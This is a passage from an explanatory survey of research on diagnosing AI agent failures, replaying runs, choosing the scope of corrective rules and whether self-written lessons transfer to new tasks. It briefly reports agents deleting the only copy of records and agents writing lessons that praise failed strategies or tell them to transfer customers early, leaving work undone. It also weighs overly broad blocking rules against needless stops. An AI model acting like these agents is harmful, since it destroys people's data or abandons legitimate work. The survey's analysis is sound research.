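The two models sometimes benefit from opposite repairs. Liao and Liang made new runs for the 37 failures on which the models had disagreed. On average, the 7B agent did better with its own choice by 0.33, and the 14B model did so by 0.18. These runs show that real reversals exist but not how common they are, because they covered only cases where the models had already disagreed.

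Running more tests with a model other than the agent's own improved the choice of repair only slowly. In ALFWorld, testing each repair twenty times with the 14B model led to choices about as good as testing it once with the 7B agent, and took more than 30 times as much computing time.

### Readers against runs

Liao and Liang also compared these results with judgements made by reading alone. They gave the judge, Qwen3.8-flash, each log, the list of possible repairs and the identity of the agent that would carry on. On 30 ALFWorld failures selected because some single repair was known to help, its choices lost 0.53. The log doesn't show what is inside closed containers, so the judge often couldn't determine where the missing object was. When the researchers supplied the contents, the loss fell to 0.19. The judge then picked the right kind of action every time, but it chose the best step in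 only 47% of cases.

The same judge lost only 0.06 in a simple grid world where everything is visible. A reader can therefore do well when the log contains the relevant facts, but choosing the best moment to intervene also requires predicting how the agent will behave afterwards.

One of the researchers, who was new to ALFWorld, had similar trouble. They spent 4.4 hours choosing repairs for 60 failures, and marked the information as insufficient in 44 of them. Their choices had an average net gain of 0.34, compared with 0.12 for random choices and 0.82 for choices based on the agent's own runs. This was only one newcomer, so the result is a poor guide to how an experienced engineer would do.

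Testing a repair on the right agent doesn't take many runs. On the ordinary 7B failures in ALFWorld, three runs per repair lost only 0.02 compared with five. But runs can only test repairs that someone has proposed, and people's "if only" thoughts cover few of the possibilities. Models have a similar limitation. When Qwen3.8-flash named one step and proposed two alternatives, six test runs gave an average net gain of 0.32. Even picking the better alternative with perfect hindsight would have given only 0.37.

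### Repairs after an upgrade

Upgrading an agent's model also changes the executor. Liao and Liang produced four successors to the 7B agent by training it further on repairs that had worked for it. From the same points in the failed runs, the successors succeeded 21% to 46% of the time without any repair, compared with 12% for the original agent. Yet they were the worst models for choosing the original's repairs, with more than twice the loss of the 14B model. They did about equally well with repairs that made a large difference to the original.

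The successors no longer needed a repair at between 73% and 82% of the steps where the original agent had needed one. At those steps, the successors' own best alternative was no better than the old repair. A company that upgrades an agent should therefore test whether the agent still needs each correction, as well as whether the correction still works. If the company still uses the old model somewhere, results from the new one are a poor guide to which corrections the old one needs.

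Such a check needs a comparison with the random variation between runs. In the customer-service test, further training left another model's success rate unchanged, but 48% of the repairs that had seemed worthwhile before the training no longer did in runs of the newly trained model. Two halves of the original model's own runs gave different results for 50% of the repairs. Without that comparison, a developer might have attributed the change to the further training.

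Choices of what to do transferred between models better than choices of when to do it. With the step held fixed, the repairs that the 14B and Llama models chose in ALFWorld were worth 0.68 and 0.73 to the 7B agent, compared with 0.72 for its own choices. In WebShop, where no single action was best for every model, other models' choices were worth 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the agent's own. If this holds more widely, the "do A" part of a rule may carry over to an upgraded model better than the "in situations of type S" part. That is a long extrapolation, because one step in one run is much narrower than a type of situation.

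These losses may be larger or smaller for the agents that companies now use. The deployed models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers could restore every environment, and each repair changed a single action. But the problem is general, because whether a repair helps depends on what the agent would have done without it.

### How faithful is the replay?

All these methods depend on the restored run matching the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether it does on 24 saved states from an agent benchmark in which tools fail at random. A fixed program made the decisions, so a model's randomness couldn't affect the result.

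Restoring an exact copy of a saved state did not always reproduce what happened next in the live run. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of 24 states. At a failure rate of 20%, it diverged in 20. Five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so a developer who compared only the copies would have missed the divergence.

The cause was that the saved states didn't include the run's position in the fixed sequence from which programs usually draw their "random" numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, all 24 states matched the live run.

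The divergence never changed the final grade, probably because the program kept retrying failed tools until they worked. No model was involved, so it is unknown how often such a mismatch would change an agent's result. Still, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement of this kind in the replay methods they reviewed, which included DoVer and Causal Agent Replay. The basic check is to restore a run, change nothing, and see whether it continues as the live run did. Exact agreement may be impossible with a model that another company hosts, in which case developers have to compare success rates over many runs. In a small trial with one such model, the researchers repeated identical requests with the same random seed, and the answers differed in all four comparisons.

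Exact replay can also be the wrong test. The agent described earlier chose an export tool that works 84% of the time over one that works 60% of the time, and was unlucky. If developers restore the exact fault, the better tool fails in every rerun, so switching to the other one looks like an excellent repair. If they let chance vary, switching has a net gain of 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24. Exact replay tests whether switching would have saved that particular run, while letting chance vary comes closer to testing whether the agent chose badly.

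Varying chance in this way doesn't remove all the hindsight, because hidden facts stay the same. In every rerun of the disk-space incident, the old folder would hold the only copy of the records, although most old folders don't.

### Incidents that nobody can rerun

Many real incidents can't be restored. Luan and colleagues' method requires developers to reset or restore anything outside the agent that affects the run, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. An agent can't unsend an email to a customer, for example. To restore the disk-space incident, the company would need a copy of the disk from before the deletion, and if it had one, it could recover the records.

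The company could rebuild the situation with dummy files to test whether asking the administrator first would have prevented the deletion, but someone would have to decide how the simulated administrator replies. Asking will look like a dependable fix if the simulated administrator always offers to check the folder first, but useless if it replies "yes, delete it". The company could ask the real administrator what they would have said, but they now know what was in the folder, which could influence their answer.

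The test would also have to define success correctly. If it counted any run that left enough room on the disk as a success, the original deletion would succeed every time, and no repair could have a positive net gain.

Even a perfect replay would show only what would have prevented this particular loss. Suppose it showed that asking about the folder would have saved the records nine times out of ten. Three of the four candidate rules would have made the agent ask, so each would get a net gain of 0.9. The fourth, "never delete a folder named 'old-backup'", would have saved the records every time and would get 1.0. Ranking the rules by these scores would put the most obviously overfitted one first, because the replay tests each rule only on the folder that caused the loss.

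## How much can one incident tell us about the right rule?

Choosing among the four candidate rules for the disk-space agent takes evidence from other deletions. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a learning procedure that helps decide which deletions to look at. It keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far and drops a rule when a new example contradicts it. The remaining rules make up the version space.

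After the incident, all four candidates are in the version space. The table lists other deletions that the company might find in its records.

| Further case | Should the agent have asked? | Rules it eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted "archive-2019", the only copy of some contracts | Yes | Never delete "old-backup"; ask if the name contains "backup" |
| Deleted "backup-march" after confirming that a newer backup held the same files | No | Ask if the name contains "backup"; never delete without approval |
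| Deleted another "old-backup" folder after confirming a second copy | No | All except "ask unless another copy exists" |
| Cleared scratch files that had no copy and no value | No | Ask unless another copy exists; never delete without approval |

None of the four rules fits both the first and last cases, so the right rule wasn't on the list. A reviewer could add "ask before deleting data unless you have confirmed that another copy exists or the files are scratch files", which fits the incident and all four further cases.

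The approval rule fits every harmful deletion the company could find, because it always makes the agent ask. The company can reject it only by finding a case in which the agent was right to go ahead without asking, so reviewing failures alone can't show that a rule is too broad. Someone also has to label the harmless cases correctly, because an agent that deleted a folder without checking may just have been lucky that nobody missed it.

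Some cases eliminate far more rules than others. Suppose a reviewer describes the incident by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the folder's name contains "backup", and considers every rule that requires some subset of these facts to match the incident and ignores the rest. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules, and they all fit the incident. A harmless run that differs from the incident in one fact eliminates 512 of them, because half the rules ignore that fact and so would also apply to the harmless run. One that differs in five facts eliminates only 32. A second failure eliminates more rules the more it differs from the first. If it differs in one fact, 512 rules remain, and if it differs in five, 32 remain. The reviewer should therefore look for harmless runs that closely resemble the incident and for failures that differ from it in many facts.

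### Rules tested against look-alike cases

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses close matches of this kind to test a system that detects and responds to agents' incidents. In its simulated household, one dangerous task is to put a fork in the microwave, and the harmless counterpart is to put in a potato. Checks written by the researchers raised no false alarms in 50 harmless tasks. When GPT-5 wrote the checks, some were too narrow ("put metal fork in microwave") and others were too broad ("microwave may cause a fire hazard"). GPT-5's checks were tested only on dangerous tasks, so the results don't show how often the broad ones would have interfered with harmless tasks such as microwaving a potato.

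After each incident, the system also writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Xiao and colleagues count the rule as a success if it prevents the same incident in later runs. A rule like "never delete a folder named 'old-backup'" would pass this test.

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises safety rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It narrows a rule that flags safe runs and broadens one that misses unsafe runs. In the paper's example, a rule blocks every destructive file command. After false alarms, the system adds an exception for temporary files. The rule then misses folders deleted with a different command, so the system adds a second condition that blocks that command. But the exception doesn't apply to the second condition, so the rule would again block some harmless clean-up.

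Even the expert-written rules that AutoSpec started from had the wrong scope. For agents that run code, they flagged 31 safe runs and missed one unsafe run. For household robots, they flagged no safe runs but missed 35 unsafe ones. AutoSpec's revised rules made 2 errors with code and 7 with robots. The robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so they probably include runs that AutoSpec had learned from. In a separate test on the 30% of robot runs it had not learned from, AutoSpec's rules caught 89% of the unsafe runs, and 80% of the runs they flagged were unsafe.

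A rule that passes tests on new cases may still be wrong if none of those cases is close to the rule's boundary. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), an agent wrote patterns that specify which strings of text to accept. When the researchers searched for likely boundary cases, they found errors in about a quarter of the patterns that had passed every hidden test. Some wrongly accepted an empty string, for example.

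### How the examples were chosen

Several rules may still fit all the cases a company has found. If those cases are a random draw from the situations the right rule covers, the narrowest of these rules has the most support, which psychologists call the size principle. Suppose one rule covers 10 kinds of deletion, another covers those 10 and 90 more, and both seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of drawing any particular kind is 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one. A single example that fits both rules therefore favours the narrow one by 10 to 1, and three such examples favour it by 10³, or 1,000, to 1.

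Reviewed incidents aren't a random sample of failures, though. Companies review failures that did serious damage and that somebody noticed. The accounts department discovered the missing records because it needed them. Suppose the narrow rule covers only accounts data, and no other department reports its losses. Every reported incident will then involve accounts data whichever rule is right, so even thirty incidents would give no reason to prefer the narrow rule. Reviewing only serious failures can cause the opposite mistake, a rule that is too broad because its writers took ruinous deletions to be typical.

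People usually generalise further from varied examples than from similar ones. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, found that this depends on people assuming that someone helpful selected the examples. That assumption doesn't hold for incidents, which nobody selects to teach a reviewer where a rule should stop.

### Trading length against fit

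The principle of minimum description length is another way to choose between rules. Each rule's score is its length plus the length of a list of the cases it gets wrong, and the preferred rule is the one with the lowest score.

Suppose the company has a record of 1,000 deletions. Identifying the bad one as an exception takes about 10 bits, while writing a careful rule might take 60. The rule becomes worthwhile only when it accounts for more than six bad deletions, so by this measure one incident doesn't justify it. A much shorter rule that interrupted 300 harmless deletions would do far worse, because listing those as exceptions would take about 3,000 bits. But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and losing the only copy of some records is much worse than asking a needless question.

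Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, apply the principle to rules that language models write after failing to use software tools correctly. A model compares each failed run with a correct one and proposes an if-then rule, which the system keeps only if it improves performance on the same question. The system then tries deleting each rule, or widening it from one tool to a category of tools. It accepts a change that lowers this total:

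α × (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of failures collected, k is the number the rules correct, and α sets how heavily length counts. If the rules correct 90 of 100 failures, the second part is 47 bits. If deleting a rule reduces the number corrected to 80, the second part rises to 72 bits, so the system deletes that rule only if the reduction in length, weighted by α, is more than 25 bits.

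The second part is highest when the rules correct half the failures. If they correct fewer than half, losing more corrections improves the score. Going from 40 corrections to 30, for example, lowers it from 97 bits to 88. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting no failures would minimise this part, but reply that the procedure never ends up there because it starts from rules that already work well. That defence holds only if the starting rules correct more than half the failures.

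The formula counts only failures, which is a bigger problem for choosing a rule's scope. A rule incurs no penalty for spoiling runs that used to succeed. The researchers also set α by accuracy on the failures. "Never delete anything without approval" would score very well, since it is short and would correct every harmful deletion.

The tests on new questions do include questions the model could already answer, so they measure the rules' net effect. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks.

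| Rules given to the model | ToolHop, random questions | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL, random questions | BFCL, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 35.1% | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| All proposed rules | 27.6% | 42.1% | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| Rules left after applying the formula | 31.1% | 43.1% | 56.6% | 48.5% |

The formula cut the rules from 72 to 67 on ToolHop and from 151 to 121 on BFCL, and accuracy improved. When a language model merged the rules instead, accuracy on the random questions was 27.5% and 52.1%, no better than when all the rules were kept. The rules therefore seem to help overall, although the tests are small. ToolHop had only 51 questions with new tools, so the gain of 8 percentage points there is about four questions.

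Two of the published sample rules also give opposite advice for similar questions. One is to find a paternal grandfather directly, without looking up unnecessary relatives. The other is to find a maternal grandfather by looking up the mother first and then her father. Both rules could have corrected the failures that produced them, which was all the initial check required.

### Counting the harmless runs

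A company choosing between a broad rule and a narrow one needs to know how many harmless runs each would stop. Suppose 100 of an agent's last 100,000 runs failed, and the company compares two rules that make the agent stop and ask.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 5,000 | 20 |
| Failures prevented | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless runs stopped | 4,910 | 10 |
| Harmless runs stopped per failure prevented | 54.6 | 1 |

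A reviewer who looked only at the failures would choose the broad rule, because it prevents 90 of them and the narrow rule prevents 10. Whether that is the right choice depends on how bad a failure is compared with a needless stop. The narrow rule is worth having if a failure is worse than one needless stop. Choosing the broad rule instead prevents 80 more failures but adds 4,900 needless stops, or about 61 for each extra failure prevented. If each stop takes two minutes of the administrator's time, the broad rule is better whenever a failure is worse than losing about two hours of work. Losing the only copy of a company's records is probably much worse than that.

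This assumes that the administrator thinks about every question. If 5,000 questions lead the administrator to approve by habit, and the broad rule then prevents only 9 failures, it prevents fewer than the narrow rule and still produces 491 times as many needless questions.

A single incident provides none of the figures in the table. The company can apply each rule to its old logs to estimate how many runs the rule would stop, which doesn't require knowing how those runs turned out. Estimating how many failures each rule would prevent is harder, since failures may be few and some may have gone unnoticed.

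### Waiting for the next failure

A period without failures after a company adopts a rule is weak evidence that the rule works unless it covers many runs. If failures occur once in 1,000 runs, the chance of 1,000 clean runs under a useless rule is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%, the usual standard for 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. In general, n clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms in 50 harmless tasks, so by the same arithmetic the false-alarm rate on such tasks could be as high as about 6%.

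A useful rule can easily fail this test. A rule that halves the failure rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. The narrow rule in the table prevents a tenth of all failures, and reliably detecting that improvement would take about 1.5 million runs with the rule and another 1.5 million without it.

Testing a rule is much quicker in situations where it applies. Half of the 20 runs that the narrow rule stopped would have failed. If the company can recreate those situations, five runs in a row without a failure would be good evidence that the rule works within its scope, because such a streak would happen only 3% of the time without the rule. The test would not show whether that scope is right.

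When a company writes a rule after several incidents close together, the failure rate would probably fall even without the rule, as it would for hospitals that act after a bad period. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a week and averages one failure. By chance alone, it will have four or more failures in about one week a year. If the company adopts a useless rule after such a week, there is a 98% chance that the following week will have fewer than four failures, and on average it will have one. If it does have one, the rule will seem to have cut failures by at least three-quarters.

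A cluster of failures can also have a real cause, such as a faulty update, so the company should still investigate it. To judge the rule, the company should compare later weeks with the long-run average, not with the bad week. Alternatively, it should give the rule to a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the two halves.

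## Do rules that agents write from failures work on new tasks?

A company may wait months to find out whether a rule has reduced failures, but researchers can test agents' rules much sooner because a benchmark supplies hundreds of tasks that a program can score. An agent writes lessons from its failures on some of these tasks, called source tasks. The researchers then freeze the lessons and test the agent on held-out tasks, which it hasn't seen before. Two studies from October 2026 ran this kind of test. In one, the agents had to work out what had gone wrong, while in the other they received precise corrections and had to work out the rule behind them.

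### Learning only from failures

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent learn from tasks that its model had failed in all three trial runs. The agent started with no lessons and worked through these tasks in order. It updated its lessons after a failure and moved straight on after an occasional success. It could see error messages and other responses to its actions, but neither the agent nor the software that updated its lessons received the official result of a run.

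The study covered three ways of storing lessons. ReasoningBank adds written lessons to a collection. SkillOpt revises a single instruction document and keeps a revision only if it raises the agent's score on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness maintains general strategies along with procedures for particular kinds of task. The study tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol, though it ran the most expensive with only some of the methods. The tasks came from ALFWorld's simulated household, the WebShop store, customer-service conversations and a set of working websites.

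After each update, the agent retried the tasks that the update was based on, and some of the retries succeeded. On the websites, their success rate ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, depending on the model and site. Scores on held-out tasks mostly stayed flat or fell. On a social forum, for example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 11.1% of its retries, but its success rate on held-out tasks fell from 56% to 48%. In WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average held-out score with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100. One exception was Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, whose WebShop score rose from 21.6 to 32.2.

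Zhao and colleagues extended the household test to 800 failed tasks for three of the models, but the extra experience didn't help much. The agents again solved some of the tasks they had previously failed, without a lasting improvement on held-out tasks.

The individual results are noisy. The forum test had only 27 held-out tasks, and the agent attempted each once, so the fall from 56% to 48% is a difference of two tasks. The case for weak transfer depends on the same pattern appearing across many models, methods and environments. The successful retries are also imperfect evidence that the lessons worked. An agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail it four times in a row 41% of the time, so the next attempt might have succeeded without any lesson.

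### How the lessons went wrong

Three paid annotators checked lessons against the failed runs they came from, looking for four kinds of error. The table gives the share of updates with each error for the two models whose Evo-Harness lessons they inspected. The ranges cover household, customer-service and shopping tasks, and one update can contain several errors.

| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
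|---|---|---|---|
| Praising what caused the failure | An agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching drawers, found the statue on a shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. Its lesson recommended exhaustive searching as a successful strategy. | 28–30% | 20–32% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | An agent had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" but settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers". Its lesson was to confirm the current category from the page's labels and filters, which it had already done. | 32–44% | 25–39% |
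| Losing a condition | A shopping agent had to click "Back to Search" before starting a new search. Its lesson was to click that button whenever it was on a results page, which would prevent it from opening any product. | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Giving harmful instructions | A phone-support agent wrote that it should transfer a customer to a person after three failed explanations, even if it still had repairs to try. | 33–37% | 23–27% |

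The rates were often higher with the other two methods. With ReasoningBank on customer-service tasks, 53.2% of Qwen's updates blamed the wrong cause.

Hiding the official results probably contributed to the first error, since an agent that believes it succeeded will try to explain its success. Leaving a condition out of a rule is a mistake about scope, like the missing stopping condition in ACE's playlist example.

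The phone-support lesson shows how one of these errors can affect later runs. In one run, a customer asked exactly which buttons to press, and the agent decided to explain how to turn on data roaming. It then cited the lesson and transferred the customer instead, leaving six required actions undone. In another, the agent confused the customer by telling them to look in the phone's settings for "run_speed_test", the internal name of a diagnostic tool. It then treated the customer's failure to find this as grounds for a transfer. Zhao and colleagues didn't rerun either conversation without the lesson, and they acknowledge that removing it might not have led to success.

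### Correct lessons that still didn't transfer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether wrong lessons were the whole problem by comparing agents given all the lessons, only those that people had checked and found correct, or none. They ran this comparison in five combinations of model, method and environment, two with Qwen3.5-27B and three with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Keeping only correct lessons modestly improved success on source tasks in all five combinations. But in four of them, the final held-out score was no higher than without lessons. Three of the five combinations used GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, so at least two of the four that didn't improve used it.

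A lesson can be true of the task it came from without helping on other tasks. When Zhao and colleagues read the correct lessons, they found them tied to particular steps and conditions of their source tasks. Removing the wrong lessons also left the agents with fewer lessons overall, so a larger collection of correct ones might still help. But the result means that whether a lesson accurately describes a past failure is a poor test of whether to keep it.

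Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the restrictions on learning in experiments with Qwen3.5-27B. Some agents received the official feedback on each failed run. In customer-service tasks, this included the exact action the agent had missed, such as changing the address on a particular order. Held-out scores were slightly higher than when agents learned from failures without feedback. Other agents could resume a failed task while reflecting on it, to investigate what had gone wrong and try corrections. This also helped a little, and allowing 20 extra turns was only slightly better than allowing five.

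On all four websites, agents that learned only from successful runs finished with the highest scores on held-out tasks. Agents that learned from a mix of successes and failures usually gained less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success provides a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failure shows what went wrong.

However, this comparison varies task difficulty as well as whether the runs succeeded. The successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three preliminary runs, and the failures from tasks it had never solved. The held-out tasks were not selected this way, and the model could already solve many of them. Lessons from manageable tasks may suit such a test better than lessons from very hard ones, regardless of whether the runs behind them succeeded or failed.

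### Inferring a category from corrections

In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent can find the rule behind corrections to its work. Their benchmark, CLR-Bench, gives the agent a list of exactly which items it handled wrongly, so it mostly doesn't have to diagnose its own failures.

In one of its tasks, the agent writes a program to count the flights on a company's expense claims, excluding those in "review queue B8". The agent knows from its instructions that the label stands for a real-world category, but it has only one example, Lufthansa. After a wrong attempt, it learns that Thai Airways also belongs to B8 and that ITA Airways does not. The hidden category is the founding members of Star Alliance, an airline partnership.

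The category can't be "European airlines", because that would leave out Thai Airways and include ITA Airways. A list containing only Lufthansa and Thai Airways fits all the evidence so far, and a program that uses it will pass the practice task. But the test also includes United Airlines, another founding member, which did not appear in the feedback. It also includes similar airlines outside the category, so the agent can't pass by excluding everything that looks plausible.

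The benchmark has 20 series of tasks, each with four levels. Each level adds one hidden category to those from earlier levels. The test at level k uses five sets of records. In 5 − k of them, the only category members are the examples named in the instructions. Each of the other k sets contains new members of one hidden category. An agent that applies each rule only to the values it has seen will therefore score (5 − k)/5, which is 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% at the four levels, or 50% on average.

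The table shows three of the six learning methods Qiu and colleagues tested. GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, and Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a set of notes after every attempt. With GPT-6 Luna, an agent that never updated its notes averaged 47.8%.

| Method with GPT-6 Luna | Corrections only | Corrections and a general hint | Gain from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 52.5% | 67.0% | 14.5 points |
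| GEPA | 49.5% | 66.0% | 16.5 points |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 52.8% | 68.3% | 15.5 points |

Learning from corrections alone, the best of these scored 5 points higher than the agent that never learned. The agents mostly wrote lists of exceptions. In 92.5% of cases, ACE's programs excluded the member that the feedback had revealed, but they excluded new members of the same category in only 12.2%. In the airline task, its playbook named the two confirmed members and included an instruction to go by the "exact airline value", and each new correction made the list longer.

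Practice scores did not predict performance on test sets with new members. ACE passed 95% of the practice levels but got only 8% of those test sets right.

A cautious agent might reasonably refuse to generalise from two members and one non-member, so Qiu and colleagues also made lists fail during practice. From the second attempt on, the practice records contained another new member. ACE usually added that member to its list, but it excluded the remaining member, which it had never seen, only 9.5% of the time. An agent that reread the full record of its earlier programs and feedback, with no written lessons, excluded the unseen member 42.0% of the time, up from 19.5% in ordinary practice. The full record showed that a list had already failed, but the written lessons apparently left out why this mattered.

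### A hint about what kind of rule to look for

The general hint didn't name any category. It was that each label stands for a well-known named group, and that the agent should choose the best-known group that fits the corrections and apply it to every value. ACE's playbook then listed B8 as Star Alliance, which is slightly too broad because the true category contains only the founding members.

Most of the improvement came from explaining what the labels mean. In a separate comparison, this explanation improved ACE by 19.0 points and Dynamic Cheatsheet by 13.0. Instructions to decide which category fits and apply it, without the explanation, added only 2.5 and 2.2. Even when the explanation was given only at the first level, it raised both methods to about 64%, though later levels used different categories. The agents had learned something about what kind of rule to look for, which is more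 useful on a new task than another exception.

The same hint made two other methods worse. EvoSkill, which builds a library of skills, fell from 46.0% to 42.0%, and ReasoningBank fell from 33.5% to 30.0%. Both began to exclude whole groups that they had guessed. The share of non-members that their programs counted correctly fell from 84% to 62% for EvoSkill and from 51% to 31% for ReasoningBank. Encouraging an agent to generalise can therefore replace rules that are too narrow with rules that are too broad.

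The sixth method, Training-Free GRPO, extracted no lessons because none of its attempts succeeded. It makes several attempts at once and extracts lessons only when some succeed and others fail.

### A stronger model

GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model than Luna, did much better with the same corrections and no hint. It reached 78.3% with ACE, compared with Luna's 52.5%, and 78.5% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, compared with 52.8%. Sol got 59% and 60% of the test sets with new members right, while Luna got 8% with each method. The hint added only 3.0 and 5.5 points, because Sol was already looking for categories.

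Qiu and colleagues used Luna to classify what ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet wrote about each label. Working from corrections alone, Luna named the category or listed its members in 6% of cases, and Sol did so in 58%. When an agent's notes identified the category, its program excluded 89% of the new members and correctly counted 93% of the non-members. When the notes contained only the values from practice, the program excluded 9% of the new members. The main difficulty was therefore writing down the category, rather than applying it.

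Sol also made some errors worse. Before receiving any feedback, it scored 32.5%, because it guessed categories such as European airlines and excluded their members. With ReasoningBank, its score fell to 24.8%, and its programs correctly counted only 21% of the non-members. Even a model that is better at proposing categories needs a method that tests them against the evidence.

The size of the gap between Luna and Sol partly reflects how Qiu and colleagues chose the categories. They selected ones that Luna could only partly work out from the feedback, so Luna was bound to do poorly to some extent. Sol would do worse on a benchmark built around the categories it finds difficult. Still, Luna could do better than its lessons suggested. When Qiu and colleagues gave it the feedback in a single prompt and asked directly which other values belonged, it identified 44% of the new members. ACE, GEPA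 and Dynamic Cheatsheet excluded between 6% and 12%, so part of the weakness comes from how these methods have the model write its lessons.

### When failures taught more

Other researchers have found that lessons from failures do help on new tasks. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) studied an agent running on GPT-5-mini in a simulated phone with 12 apps. The agent learned from eight users' data, and they tested it on data from two other users, who had the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. After failing to email people because it had used their names as addresses, the agent wrote a lesson to look up each address first. It wrote another lesson after it tried to reschedule an event and created a new calendar entry without deleting the old one. It later applied this lesson when replacing a series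 of wine tastings, a different task with a similar structure.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares lessons from failures and successes on 720 tasks that required GPT-5.5 to find and use several tools. The agent didn't have the correct answers, but every wrong tool call returned an error message, so it could learn from mistakes in runs that later succeeded and from good steps in runs that failed. Lessons from failures helped it more in finding the tools it needed, while lessons from successes reduced wasted calls.

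*EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a simulated robot's runs into smaller goals, such as picking up a hammer. Each of the system's lessons states when it applies and what result the robot should check for afterwards.

| Study | No lessons | From successes | From failures | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allard and colleagues, phone tasks | 48.3% | 49.9% | 58.9% | 56.1% |
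| *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, tool use | 68.1% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Gu and colleagues, household robots | 50.0% | 62.7% | Not tested | 68.0% |

These results don't favour either failures or successes as a source of lessons. In Allard and colleagues' study, the advantage of failures came entirely from tasks that involved finding information, where they raised the success rate from 53.6% to 67.9%. This was a gain of four tasks out of 28, averaged over three runs. Lessons from successes did slightly better on tasks that involved carrying out several steps. In the tool-use study, the differences in accuracy between the three sets of lessons were too small to be statistically reliable. In Gu and colleagues' study, the robot achieved some smaller goals during its failed runs, so some of the extra lessons came from those successes.

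In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit from failures. On science experiments and Minecraft crafting tasks, lessons from failures alone worked better than lessons from successes alone, and using both worked best. The soldiers in Ellis and Davidi's navigation course likewise improved more when they reviewed both successes and failures. But the agent's lessons from failures also made it fail more often on tasks it could otherwise solve.

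Knowing the result of each run partly explains why these agents learned from failures when Zhao and colleagues' agents mostly didn't. When Allard and colleagues hid the results, only 70% of the agent's judgements about whether it had succeeded were correct, and the gain from its lessons, using both successes and failures, fell from 7.8 points to 2.9. Knowing the results can't be the whole explanation, because official feedback produced only limited gains in Zhao and colleagues' study.

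The difficulty of the source tasks may matter more. Allard and colleagues' agent solved around half of its source tasks without any lessons, so many of its failures were probably on tasks it could almost do. If the agent can do everything in a task except find an email address, a lesson that fixes this helps with every later task that includes an email. An agent that fails a task every time may lack several abilities, and a lesson about one of them won't be enough. No experiment here varied only the difficulty of the source tasks, so this explanation is untested.

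How much lessons help also seems to depend on the kind of knowledge they contain. A lesson about how an app handles addresses remains true whoever is using the phone. Customer-service conversations depend more on the individual request and how the customer responds, and lessons have helped less there. Allard and colleagues' method raised success on such tasks only from 36.7% to 38.0%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, lessons alone raised success on crafting tasks with new items from 56.3% to 73.0%, while the score in retail customer service fell from 86.8% to 85.1%.

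Stating when a lesson applies can help too. In Gu and colleagues' study, checking that condition before using a lesson raised the success rate from 58.3% to 64.3%, with no change to the lessons.

### Diagnosis, abstraction or the model

Poor diagnosis explains some of the weak transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons gave the wrong cause or described a mistake as correct, and Allard and colleagues' agent learned less when it had to judge its own runs. But agents with verified lessons or precise feedback still transferred little, so abstraction is a separate problem. Diagnosis can't explain the failure in CLR-Bench, where the corrections are always right and Luna still turned them into lists.

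Better models will probably reduce both problems. Under Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had lower error rates than Qwen3.5-27B in 10 of 12 comparisons, and GPT-6 Sol found categories that GPT-6 Luna missed. Zhao and colleagues tested no model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results may understate what the best current models can learn from failures.

It's less clear how far the progress on CLR-Bench will carry over to real incidents. Qiu and colleagues deliberately used categories that the model already knew, such as airline alliances and the member countries of international organisations. An agent that thinks of Star Alliance can recall the other members. The disk-space agent couldn't identify the folders that hold the only copy of something just by naming that category, because there is no published list of them and the membership changes whenever somebody makes or deletes a backup.

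An agent also has to follow its rule at the right moment. In CLR-Bench, the agent could write the members of a category into a program, which applied the rule every time. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied a harder case, where players have to apply what they have learned move by move. They compared people with four kinds of self-improving agent in Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a game about trapping a cat.

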